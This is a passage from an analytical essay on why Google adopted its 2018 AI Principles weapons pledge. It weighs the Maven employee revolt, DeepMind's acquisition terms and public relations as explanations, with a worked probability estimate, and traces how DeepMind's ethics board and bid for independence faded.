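Universities were training more AI specialists, and Belfield saw early that each would become easier to replace unless demand grew as fast. A larger workforce that had not spent years at the same small conferences might also be less united. Belfield left open whether either would happen, since demand could well keep pace.

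An employer can also deliberately reduce its workers' leverage. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company had learnt from the affair to crack down on internal communication, and had shut many mailing lists and its internal social network. If that is right, Google closed the kind of channel that had let employees find out about Maven. Managers had some reason to want this, because a company that gave in over drones could expect demands about pay and conditions next. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found in a regression analysis that when technology workers protest over social issues, labour activism at the same company becomes more likely six months to a year later.

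Later events fit the prediction. By November 2021 Google was seeking a place in JEDI's successor, and in 2026 a staff protest did not stop the agreement on classified work. The 44 American organisers interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) described a similar decline in the wider industry, with growing insecurity and few means of holding employers to ethical commitments. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because other explanations predict much the same. If Google had made the pledge for the sake of its image, it would also have had little reason to keep it once the public stopped paying attention.

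### Why staff got less than they asked for

The main objection to this view is that protest explains when Google acted but not what it promised. Employees had asked for a ban on all "warfare technology" that also covered contractors. Google renounced weapons but remained open to other military work, and it made no promise about contractors. It also let the Maven contract run until March 2019 instead of cancelling it immediately. If the staff had dictated the outcome, the argument goes, the text would look more like their petition, so somebody else must have decided what the pledge would cover.

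Bargaining explains much of the gap between the petition and the pledge. Greene had put government contracts at the centre of her strategy, while the petitioners wanted Google out of "the business of war" entirely. A promise to refuse weapons but keep cybersecurity and recruitment work lies between the two positions, as one would expect of a settlement. It gave the protesters what they cared about most and restricted the cloud division comparatively little. It also took the form they had demanded, a public, company-wide policy on what Google would not build. According to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, Peter Asaro, who co-wrote the academics' letter, called the promise on weapons "really strong" but thought the wording on surveillance left too much room.

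The academics' letter also weakens one piece of evidence for DeepMind's influence on the content. The academics asked Google to renounce autonomous weapons in almost exactly the words that DeepMind's founders signed that July, so the phrasing doesn't show what DeepMind in particular had been asking for.

Bargaining does not explain exactly what the pledge ruled out, however. Employees were alarmed that Maven's software would help other people choose targets, and a pledge written to satisfy them would have explicitly banned such software. The phrase "directly facilitate" leaves unclear whether it was banned. Most likely, the revolt forced Google to refuse some work categorically, and managers and their lawyers then decided how much the refusal would cover. They may have had a draft to work from. In the first days of March, a month before the petition became public, a spokesperson told Conger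 and Cameron that the company was developing "policies and safeguards" for military uses of machine learning. Staff had been arguing about Maven for about a week by then, so their anger could have prompted this work, but Google could also have begun it before any of them complained.

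## The case that the pledge was public relations or existing company policy

If Google was already working on safeguards when the Maven story broke, the revolt may only have sped up something the company would have published anyway. Sceptics think Google wrote the pledge to end a scandal, while sympathisers think it put in writing the company's long-standing reluctance to work for the military. People often merge the two accounts because in both of them Google gave up little that it wanted, but they need different evidence. A sceptic has to show that the promise was weak or that managers were thinking mainly about the press. A sympathiser has to find evidence that the policy existed before 2018, and preferably before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

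Only the existing-policy explanation conflicts directly with the claim that DeepMind influenced the pledge, because if Google already refused weapons work, it would not have needed to take the idea from DeepMind. Google could still have taken the idea from DeepMind if it made the pledge to protect its image.

### Fear of the press

The emails of September 2017 are the best evidence that managers cared about appearances. In them, Li worried about headlines on secret AI weapons. She called the contract "red meat to the media" and wanted to protect the "very positive images" that Google Cloud had built by promoting humane uses of AI, according to The Intercept. Black expected Google's part in Maven to come out eventually and asked whether it would be better to release the news "on our terms". The team agreed that Google should set the "narrative" quickly, but it had no press plan, and Google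 then made no announcement.

Li wrote five months before most of the staff heard about Maven, so the worry about reputation predated the petition. But in 2017 that worry led Google to keep quiet about the work, and nobody quoted in the emails proposed refusing it. Managers can protect a company's image from an embarrassing contract while it stays secret, so concern for reputation explains the pledge only in combination with the leaks and protests that made Maven public.

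Google also had more to lose from bad publicity than an ordinary defence contractor. Asaro, the co-author of the academics' letter, pointed out that Google's business relies on gathering data about its users. "They want people to trust them and trust them with their data," Asaro told the Associated Press (CBS News, *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*). Asaro was explaining why Google had let the Maven contract lapse, but the same motive would apply to the principles.

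### Room left in the wording

Critics found several ways Google could keep the pledge without changing much. Asaro objected to the surveillance item because standards differ around the world. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles about how it will*. For example, one country might let its police track faces in a crowd while another forbids it. Google did not say whether it would follow the stricter rule, the more common one or the customer's own.

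Kelleher, citing CNBC, wrote that Google's promise to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" was less explicit than its previous guidelines on AI. Google reportedly said this was because it could not control every use of its technology, which is a reasonable explanation from a company that gives away much of its software. The comparison slightly supports the view that the pledge was existing policy, because it implies that Google already had some AI guidelines.

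The pledge covered only AI, so Google could still rent out computing power. According to The Intercept, Walker made this distinction in an email about Maven's new contractor, which could use a "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI or other Cloud Services". For the same reason, the pledge did not stop Google from selling computing to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus.

These gaps weaken the promise, but they are poor evidence that Google made it in bad faith. A short list that has to cover thousands of products will use general terms. A company interested only in a good headline could have stopped on 1 June, when Greene told staff that the Maven contract would lapse. That announcement alone brought favourable coverage, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not committed to refusing other military AI contracts. Pichai went further six days later by renouncing weapons.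 He may have judged that the scandal would continue without a firm rule, since angry employees were still waiting for the principles. But in that case the sceptic's account is hard to distinguish from the one that credits the staff.

### The council that lasted nine days

The sceptics' case is stronger on enforcement, because Pichai had named no outside body to hold Google to the principles. In December 2018 Google promised an external advisory group of experts to complement its internal reviews.

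This became the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, the board that Suleyman had helped set up. Google announced it on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. James was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

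The council's collapse is better evidence that Google chose its members badly than that it never wanted outside oversight, as is sometimes claimed, since managers had announced the council and employees brought it down. The council could only have given advice anyway, so what Google did afterwards matters more. It relied on its own committees and hired outside experts for particular products. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes one such case, in which the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility assessed a tool for recognising celebrities. Google adopted its recommendations, but a consultant hired to assess one product has no power over others.

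### What Google said before it bought DeepMind

In December 2013, some weeks before it bought DeepMind, Google bought Boston Dynamics, an American company that had built several of its walking robots with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Google said it would honour the existing military contracts but did not currently "plan to move toward becoming a military contractor on its own", according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Joins The Military-Industrial Complex*.

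Google's conduct over the next few months was consistent with the statement. CIO's *Under Google, robot maker reduces dependence on military funding* (2014) tallied the payments to Boston Dynamics in federal procurement records. The company received $33.2 million in 2012 and $31.2 million in 2013, then a single payment of $1.1 million in its first eight months under Google.

Schaft, a Tokyo robotics firm that Google had also bought in 2013, made a similar choice. It came first in the December 2013 trials of a DARPA competition for disaster-relief robots, which qualified it for $1 million in further funding, according to Popular Science's *Google Rumored to be Pulling its Team From the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2014). In March 2014 it moved to the competition's self-funded track, according to CBS News' *Google turns down military money for robot competition*. Observers had already speculated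 that Google did not want ties with the military, according to IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals*.

All this happened four years before Maven, when there was no petition to answer. It shows at least that Google could turn away from military money without a staff revolt. The reasons are less clear. The procurement records covered only unclassified projects, and CIO could not establish why the payments had fallen. Google may simply have wanted the engineers to build robots for homes and factories, and $30 million a year was a small sum for it to forgo. It also kept its word about existing work. In July 2014, US Marines were testing LS-3, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot designed to carry their gear.

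The timing also makes this evidence hard to interpret. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale of DeepMind, so somebody at Google had probably heard the demand for a military ban before the company commented on Boston Dynamics. The fall in payments and Schaft's decision came later still, so they cannot show how Google would have behaved if it had never dealt with DeepMind. But no source connects the DeepMind talks with the robotics purchases. A simpler explanation would be that Google accepted the acquisition conditions so readily because it didn't want military work anyway. In that case, its reluctance would help explain the conditions and could also have led to the pledge.

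That reluctance had limits. Columbia Journalism Review cites the author Yasha Levine, who says Google had sold customised software to US intelligence agencies since 2003 and sold more after buying Keyhole, a CIA-backed project that became Google Earth. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, sat on a Pentagon advisory board, as did a Google vice president. Brookings judged that Google cast "a relatively small shadow" at the Pentagon beside contractors such as Lockheed Martin, but even these modest ties are hard to reconcile with a principled refusal. Google seems to have been willing to sell ordinary products to the security services while avoiding the reputation of an arms supplier. Scott Strawn, an industry analyst, told CIO that the company's old motto, "don't be evil", was more a public relations statement than a fixed rule, though it reflected Google's awareness that its income depended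 on users' trust. If Strawn was right, Google's reluctance was closely connected to concern for its image from the start.

The main objection to calling any of this a policy is that Google bid for Maven. Black described the bidding as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights", and Google stayed in until the end. A company with a settled rule against such work would not have entered. Google's position in 2013 looks more like a preference, which it dropped when the Pentagon offered enough business.

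### The charter begun in 2017

Google says work on the principles began before the protests. Its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* states that it began developing an "ethical charter" for AI in 2017, which resulted in the principles of 2018. Google's staff biography *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* says that Gennai co-authored the principles themselves with a group of experts in 2017. The Associated Press reported in June 2018 that Google had been forming a "patchwork of policies" on such questions for years.

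Work on the principles most likely started in 2017 and continued through the employee revolt. If the group had finished the whole text in 2017, employees could not have caused it, because most of them learned of Maven only in February 2018. But Google gave both of its accounts after the fact, and a company has reason to say it acted before anyone forced it to. Both accounts also fit badly with Greene's statement in April 2018 that Google was still drafting.

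Neither account gives a date for when the weapons item entered the draft. The earlier work that Google lists in the 2021 report was on fairness, and consisted of research on algorithmic fairness from 2014 and a company-wide programme on fairness in machine learning from 2016. A charter that grew out of this work would naturally have covered bias, privacy and safety, which are among the seven objectives that Pichai published, but there would have been less reason for it to cover weapons. Google also signed the Maven contract in the year the drafting began, and one might expect managers to have noticed a conflict if the draft had already ruled out weapons. The 2017 charter is therefore good evidence that Google would have published some AI principles without the revolt, but weak evidence that they would have included a ban on weapons. A draft from before the revolt that contained the ban could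 overturn this judgement.

### The price of leaving JEDI

Defenders of the pledge reply that it led Google to give up a chance at JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. Google withdrew on 8 October 2018, days before bids were due. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* gave two reasons: Google "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the contract were outside its government certifications.

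The Pentagon's JEDI cloud-computing contract was to handle classified data and enable new defence capabilities, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. It also raised a problem about AI because, as Asaro observed in Stanford CIS's *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*, many cloud services are tied to the AI that runs on them. The winning bidder would have had to supply such services for up to ten years without knowing which of them officers would later use to choose targets.

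The withdrawal did hurt Google's relations with the Pentagon. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, described them as "quite fraught" (Wagner, *Google announces withdrawal from DoD’s JEDI cloud contract*, 2018). Google also had reason to want the business, because it was trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing (SiliconANGLE, *Google pulls out of the race to land Pentagon’s $10B cloud computing*, 2018). And it had been preparing for this kind of work. Black had written a year earlier that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, and called this "priceless".

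But Google gave up only a poor chance of winning. A one-in-ten chance would have been worth about $1 billion in expected revenue over a decade, before costs. Even without the principles, the missing certifications or the Pentagon's decision to choose a single supplier might have kept Google out. Google said it would have bid for portions of the contract had several suppliers been allowed, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, so the principles did not rule out JEDI as a whole. If Google expected to lose, it could also have found it convenient to cite its principles as a reason for withdrawing.

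Fear of another employee revolt could also have led Google to drop its JEDI bid. Fortune (2026) reported that the backlash over Maven made Google wary of any project for the American defence industry. The pledge still had a real cost, but much of it may have come from the threat of employee protests if Google won the contract. JEDI refutes the claim that the pledge changed nothing, since Google cited its principles to a customer it had been courting. But it doesn't show that the principles would have stopped Google from pursuing a contract it expected to win.

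### How the internal reviews worked

Google also made the principles part of its project reviews. According to its 2020 report, any employee could request a review of a product, research paper or deal. A central team, which included ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, also checked planned projects for risks. The reviewers considered each principle in turn, compared the project with earlier cases, and consulted experts on how to reduce the risks. The product team then changed its plans. The central team decided whether most projects could go ahead and sent the hardest cases to a council of senior executives. These decisions could become precedents.

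Google Cloud had two committees of its own, called "Iced Tea" and "Lemonaid". Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, explains that Iced Tea reviewed building blocks for many customers, while Lemonaid reviewed custom systems requested by a single customer. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters investigation published by Euronews, describes one Lemonaid decision. In September 2020, a financial firm wanted Google's help in deciding whom to lend money to. Although Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, the committee voted unanimously against the project because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. It then barred all such deals until Google could solve the problem.

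Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) adds the case of Imagen, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. The documented refusals include these:

| Product or deal | What Google decided | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose facial recognition | Withheld it in 2018, and later released a restricted tool that recognises celebrities | Google |
| Credit scoring | Rejected a product in 2019 and paused custom deals in 2020 | Google; Euronews |
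| New services that infer emotions | Held them back in 2020 | Euronews |
| Text-to-speech models | Declined to release them as open source | Google |
| Software to judge callers' stress from voice and breathing | Turned down the customer | Kahn |
| Imagen | Withheld it from the public in 2022 | Google |

The reviews therefore had real effects, and the credit-scoring decision is as convincing a sacrifice as JEDI, because Google had clients in finance and wanted the market. But none of these products was a weapon. The reviewers were mostly applying the objectives on bias and safety, or weighing overall harm, and they could have reached the same decisions without the weapons pledge. Google and its executives also chose which cases to describe. They reported more than 100 reviews by December 2018 and more than 500 in 2023, but gave no comparable count of refusals. Rights activists told Reuters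 that committees inside a company could not be truly independent.

Google could reverse a refusal, as it did with Imagen. Reviewers at first blocked Imagen from drawing people at all, even in internal tests. After users complained, partly because other companies' programs had no such limit, researchers allowed it to draw people without photorealistic faces. By the following year, Google had agreed to make technology for photorealistic pictures of people available with filters and testing, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Better safeguards may have justified the change, but Google also faced competitive pressure, and nobody outside the company could hold it to the original decision.

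Google meanwhile moved the people who ran the reviews. Gennai had founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 with about half a dozen full-time employees. Google put the team under its compliance office in 2022, and in 2023 it began merging the reviews into its general system for managing business risks. Gennai then left, and in early 2024 Google transferred 90 per cent of the team to the trust and safety group in its global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Employees questioned whether the company could still meet its goals for responsible AI. Google had given a practical reason for merging the reviews. Generative AI had more than doubled their number in a year, and a small central team could hardly have handled them alone.

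The reorganisation probably affected the pledge more than the reviews. A risk department can check a product against whatever rules the company has, but it has less reason than the co-author of the rules to object when executives change them. The reviews continued after Google removed the weapons pledge, and in 2026 the company was still publishing reports on how it applied its AI Principles.

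## Testing the three explanations of 2018

### Who wrote the principles

Gennai founded the team that reviewed Google's projects and also led the writing of the principles it applied. In an interview for the software company HubSpot's profiles of women and nonbinary people in technology, she said she had drawn on her years leading user research in Google's Trust and Safety team. She wanted the principles to focus on "the impacts on people and society, not the company or the technology", and she singled out the idea of considering harm. She did not mention drones, the Pentagon or DeepMind, but this is weak evidence because the interview was a friendly one about her career and nobody asked about them. Still, her concerns fit the objectives on bias and safety better than the refusal of weapons.

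Published accounts disagree about when Google began work on the principles. *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2018), an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah, says that after years of patchwork policies Google had "finally put them in writing". Google's own accounts date the drafting to 2017, but 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* says that Pichai and his colleagues had been working on the principles "since the employee backlash first arose". It also says that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, took part in the discussions.

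Greene gave a fourth version on the day Pichai published the text. *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) says that "at the start of considering the contract" for Maven, Google had seen the need for principles on how customers could use its cloud and AI. Google signed that contract in September 2017 after a five-month contest, so she was probably describing the spring or summer of 2017. *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) reports that by April 2018 she was sorry Google had signed the contract without any such principles. Together, her two statements imply that Google knew it lacked rules for this kind of work and took the contract anyway.

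These accounts are compatible if Google worked separately on a general charter and on principles for military work, then combined them. Gennai's group could have been writing the charter in 2017, while Google was still undecided about military customers. After Maven drew criticism, management promised employees a more specific set of principles to guide Google's choices in "defense and intelligence contracting", as Wakabayashi and Shane reported. Pichai, Page and Brin could have settled the military principles in the spring of 2018.

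The layout of the published text fits this reconstruction. Pichai announced "seven principles", which are the seven objectives, and introduced the four refusals as "in addition to the above objectives". If the drafters had planned the document around the refusals, they would probably have counted them among the principles. Android Police (2018) likewise saw the document more as an answer to questions about machine learning that Brin had raised in Alphabet's 2017 founders' letter than as a response to military contracts. That is plausible for the objectives but less plausible for the weapons item, given what management had just promised its staff.

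No published source identifies anyone from DeepMind as a drafter. The closest evidence is Greene's remark that Google had been "working closely with our leading AI researchers to guide these principles". Hassabis and Legg would fit that description, but so would Li, who worked in Greene's division, and Dean, who by then oversaw all of Google's AI work. *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* reports that Dean told a developers' conference in May 2018 that he had signed a letter against autonomous weapons. He took this public position while the principles were still in draft, two months before he and DeepMind's founders signed the July statement. Wakabayashi and Shane also wrote that many of the company's top AI researchers feared Maven was a first step towards using AI in advanced weapons. The researchers Greene mentioned could have pressed for the weapons item without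 DeepMind's help.

Page's presence is a more promising lead for those who credit DeepMind. He was Google's chief executive when it bought the laboratory, so he presumably knew about the military ban, and Hodson described him as sympathetic to Hassabis. If 9to5Google is right that Page took part in the discussions, at least one participant had already accepted such a ban for part of the company. But nobody has reported that Page brought it up. In his post, Pichai traces the approach to the 2004 founders' letter, which Page and Brin wrote six years before DeepMind existed. Chief executives often credit their founders, though, and the letter was about taking a long-term view rather than about weapons.

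The visible evidence of DeepMind's involvement starts only when Google began applying the rules. Suleyman served on a small internal group that Google formed after the uproar over Maven to vet particular projects, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2019). Google also included senior experts from "across Alphabet" in its reviews, which could mean DeepMind staff took part. If executives trusted Suleyman to judge difficult projects, they may well have asked for his views on the draft. They could equally have brought him in afterwards because he had objected to Google's handling of Maven, or because he was already working on outside oversight.

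### How the three texts compare

If the drafters had based the pledge on DeepMind's sale terms or the staff petition, we might expect it to resemble that source. The table compares what each text covers, using reported versions of the 2014 sale condition because the contract is not public.

| | 2014 condition | Staff petition | 2018 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose technology | DeepMind's | Google's and its contractors' | Google's |
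| What it restricts | Using the technology | Building it | Designing or deploying it |
| Military work | All of it | "Warfare technology" | Weapons, and other technology meant chiefly to injure people or directly facilitate injury |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Intelligence, in Hassabis's account; surveillance, in the Times's | No separate demand | Only surveillance that violates international norms |
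| Who can change it | Unclear, and possibly Google alone | Not stated, though Google would write and enforce the policy | Google alone |

The pledge is closest in form to the petition, which also called for a public policy covering the whole company. The 2014 condition was a private term about how others could use one laboratory's work. Google could also change the pledge on its own, as it did in February 2025.

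Neither text explains the limits of the pledge, because both asked for more than Google pledged. The limits more likely came from the way Google's managers had defended Maven. According to the petition, as reproduced by the technology blog TechSparx (2018), Greene had assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". The petitioners answered that this excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", since the military could easily use the software to help with such tasks once it was delivered. The pledge makes the same distinction as Greene. It rules out technology that would "directly facilitate" injury but does not mention software that helps indirectly. Google therefore seems to have given employees the kind of document they wanted while keeping management's view of which military uses were unacceptable.

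Greene's summary of 7 June was broader than the text it described. She wrote that Google would not "support the use of AI for weaponized systems", and support could easily include software that helps an officer find a target. Her phrase recalls the academics' letter, addressed to her among others, which asked Google to "commit to not weaponizing its technology" (reproduced in Casilli, 2018, *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its*). She may just have been writing loosely for customers. But if she took the pledge to be as broad as her summary, even the people closest to the drafting understood it differently. Google later described the principles as "intentionally high-level", to leave room for changes in technology and circumstances.

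The surveillance item is the best textual argument for DeepMind's influence. According to the Times, the sale agreement barred "military or surveillance purposes", and the pledge also puts weapons beside surveillance. The petitioners did not ask for a separate ban on surveillance, but they called Maven "a customized AI surveillance engine", so anyone answering them had a reason to address the subject. The pledge also refers to international norms, which no reported version of the 2014 condition mentions. That reference could have come from the human rights and policy specialists whom Google consulted on AI, or from lawyers who wanted a narrower promise.

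Google's past conduct resembles its exit from Maven more than it resembles the pledge. In June 2018 Greene wrote that Google Cloud "honors its contracts" and would seek no further work on Maven. Google had treated Boston Dynamics's military contracts in much the same way. The similarity suggests a habit, but this is also the easiest way for any supplier to leave a controversial customer without breaking a contract. Google did not need to renounce weapons in general to end the work in either case.

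### Why the 2014 condition had no wider effect until 2018

Google accepted a military ban for DeepMind in January 2014 but made no such rule for the rest of the company for more than four years. For part of that time, nobody had to decide whether DeepMind's restriction should apply elsewhere, because the Pentagon was not yet trying to buy AI from Google. Even in 2018, Greene described some of Google Cloud's AI work as "relatively new". Google's inaction from 2014 to 2016 is therefore weak evidence of how seriously it took the terms.

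The events of 2017 are more informative. If Greene's account is right, managers considering Maven recognised that they needed rules, and they could have used DeepMind's ban as a model. It was by then the most obvious one in the company, because Google sold Boston Dynamics and Schaft to the Japanese group SoftBank that year. Yet Google signed the contract without adopting any rules. Either the decision-makers did not think of the ban as a precedent or they did not want to follow it. Google Cloud's managers may not even have known the terms of the DeepMind sale, which was negotiated in London four years earlier, in which case those terms could hardly have influenced them.

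This counts heavily against the acquisition agreement as the cause, but much less against the influence of DeepMind's leaders. No source gives the date when Hassabis and Suleyman learned of Maven. They may have learned of it in February 2018, when most employees outside the cloud division did. Their objections would then have reached Pichai in the same weeks as the petition, and the order of events could not show which was the cause. If they already knew in September 2017, they either failed to stop the contract or did not try, and their influence that autumn looks weak.

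The existing-policy explanation has its own timing problem. Years of forming these policies would not by themselves explain why Google put them in writing in June 2018, six days after the Times reported that the company would let the Maven contract lapse. A charter begun in 2017 might have come out in 2018 anyway, but it is unlikely to have been ready that week by chance, whereas the revolt explains the date without further assumptions.

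### A worked example with illustrative numbers

One way to combine these points is to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true. Multiplying these estimates gives the explanation a score, and dividing that score by the sum of all three explanations' scores gives its probability. The numbers below are guesses meant to show which assumptions matter.

Since the causes may have worked together, the example allows for four possibilities:

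- **DeepMind:** its sale conditions or its leaders would have led Google to refuse weapons even without a staff revolt.
- **Revolt:** staff forced Google to refuse weapons, perhaps using a draft that already existed, and DeepMind made no difference.
- **Image or policy:** Google would have refused weapons without either DeepMind or the revolt.
- **Revolt and DeepMind:** staff forced Google to adopt a rule, and DeepMind helped to make it a flat refusal of weapons.

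Each possibility starts at 25 per cent.

| Evidence | DeepMind | Revolt | Image or policy | Revolt and DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google made no company-wide rule until staff protested | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Google says drafting began in 2017 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The pledge refuses weapons but allows other military work | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| No source places DeepMind among the drafters | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
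| The Times reported DeepMind executives' opposition before the pledge | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All five multiplied | 0.0054 | 0.1080 | 0.0864 | 0.0630 |
| Share of the total | 2% | 41% | 33% | 24% |

The figure at the top of the DeepMind column is only 0.2 because Google would probably have made a rule before signing the Maven contract if DeepMind's influence had been enough by itself. The two figures of 0.6 in the row on the Times report are fairly high because executives whose laboratory had a military ban would probably oppose military work whether or not Pichai listened to them. Dividing each score by their total, 0.2628, gives the last row.

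DeepMind made a difference in two of the four possibilities. Their combined probability falls from 50 per cent at the start to 26 per cent. The revolt also made a difference in two, and their combined probability rises from 50 to 65 per cent.

The drafting figures of 0.3 and 0.5 rest on the assumption that if DeepMind had influenced the pledge, somebody would probably have said so in public by now. But a private conversation between Hassabis and Page might never have been reported. If public silence is just as likely with DeepMind's influence as without it, both figures should be 0.9, like the others in that row. The probabilities then become 5 per cent for DeepMind alone, 33 for the revolt alone, 27 for image or policy, and 35 for the revolt and DeepMind together. DeepMind's combined probability rises to 40 per cent, and the joint explanation becomes the most likely of the four. The revolt's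 combined probability rises only from 65 to 68 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting odds. Equal odds favour DeepMind somewhat, because it appears in two of the four possibilities. If the starting chance that DeepMind mattered were one in three, split equally between those two possibilities, the figures in the table would lower it to 15 per cent.

Multiplying also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, which is not quite true. If nobody from DeepMind took part in the drafting, the text would naturally differ from DeepMind's terms, so the rows on wording and drafting partly count the same evidence twice. Without the row on wording, DeepMind's combined probability would be 32 per cent instead of 26. Readers can reasonably choose different numbers, but only rather extreme ones would support the conclusion that DeepMind's influence would have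 been enough without the revolt. Whether DeepMind helped is a much more open question, and the answer depends largely on how much weight one gives to the lack of any record.

### Documents that would settle the question

Dated drafts of the principles would be the most useful documents. If a 2017 draft already ruled out weapons, the 2018 protests could not have produced that commitment, though they might have stopped managers from deleting it. If the weapons item first appeared in March 2018 or later, existing policy would explain the seven objectives but not the weapons item, which most needs explaining. Comments on the drafts might also identify the researchers Greene had in mind.

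Messages between DeepMind's founders and Page or Pichai, from the summer of 2017 to June 2018, would show when the founders learned of Maven and what they asked for. The strongest evidence of DeepMind's influence would be a draft that let Google judge weapons contracts case by case, followed by an objection from Hassabis and then a new draft that ruled them all out. Researchers would still need to compare that sequence with the progress of the petition, since a bad staff meeting in the same week might have prompted the change instead.

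The acquisition agreement would show how the parties defined DeepMind's technology and who could enforce the ban. It would be more useful with any legal advice Google took in 2018 on whether its cloud products contained DeepMind's work. If a lawyer warned that Google could not reliably separate the two, that would link the sale conditions directly to the decision, which nothing in the public record does. Google presumably still has most of these papers, but Gennai could probably remember when the weapons item was added to the draft and who proposed it.

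## What became of DeepMind's own safeguards before 2025

In 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a ban on military use, a promise of an ethics board and considerable independence. These protections did not depend on Google's later public commitments. By 2024, Google was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces, and nearly 200 DeepMind employees were asking it to stop. Public sources explain fairly well how DeepMind lost its independence, but they offer almost no explanation of how the military ban ended.

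### A board that met once

The ethics board was slow to start. Later in the year Google bought DeepMind, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* still described it as a work in progress. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine* dates its first meeting to August 2015, while Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) puts it in early 2016. When asked about the board that year, Hassabis said its business was confidential. In August 2024, TIME reported that it had met only once.

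If Mallaby and TIME are both right, the board had already held its only meeting when Hassabis gave that answer. People who heard him would probably have imagined a working committee. He had a fair reason to keep the discussions private, since members might need to hear about unpublished research, but that reason hardly applies to the list of members, which DeepMind also withheld. As long as nobody outside knew who sat on the board, journalists couldn't ask members whether it was still meeting.

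In October 2017, DeepMind set up a public ethics research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, which is easy to mistake for the promised board. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote that technologists "must take responsibility for the ethical and social impact of their work". But the unit's job was to study the effects of AI, not to decide who could use it.

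According to TIME, Google's AI Principles soon replaced the board. Yet in 2019 Hodson still described an Ethics Board with legal control over any future AGI. Both accounts could be true if the principles took over everyday questions while the AGI clause remained in the agreement. Or Hodson's source may have known the agreement well but not known that the board had stopped meeting. Neither company has said whether the agreement is still in force.

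Replacing the board with the AI Principles reduced DeepMind's control. If all three founders sat on the board, as Hodson heard, they had a say in its judgements and could presumably have asked for a second meeting. They had no comparable influence over the Principles. When Google's outside advisory council collapsed in 2019, the company wrote in an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that it was "going back to the drawing board".

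### The talks on independence

According to Mallaby, DeepMind began talks with Google about greater independence in 2015, the year after the sale. The founders evidently already doubted that the terms they had negotiated would be enough.

Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis fought Pichai to keep a future AGI from being "chained to Google's profit incentives", and lost. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, the founders proposed, among other things, giving DeepMind the same legal structure as a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. The Verge's summary of that report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), says Google replied that the idea made no sense after all the money Google had put in.

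Google had a reasonable commercial case. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and a nonprofit has no owners entitled to its profits. Google would have kept paying for the research with no guarantee of receiving the income or the technology. The founders had little to offer in exchange, because they had already sold the company. They could still threaten to leave, but a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with all the proceeds of the sale.

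While the talks continued, Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, which Suleyman ran. The division was building Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. Streams needed hospital records, so in 2016 Suleyman promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and he appointed a panel of outsiders to review the work. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the division would become part of Google's new health business. Hodson found that partner hospitals had three days' notice and that DeepMind seemed to have had little warning.

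DeepMind may have kept its promise about data in a literal sense. It said that no hospital contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the records for other products. The hospitals had this protection because they were outside parties with their own contracts. The review panel had much less power. One member, Mike Bracken, had resigned in December 2017 over concerns that it was more window-dressing than oversight. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, thought it was unusually strong because members could speak freely in public. Members could criticise the move to Google, but nothing in Hodson's account suggests they could have stopped it.

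DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the independence talks were over. The Journal also reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee the laboratory's future work. It appears to be the same council that handled the hardest cases under the AI Principles, and 9to5Google reported that Google did not publicly name its members. The council was therefore about as private as the old board, but Google's executives now had most of the seats.

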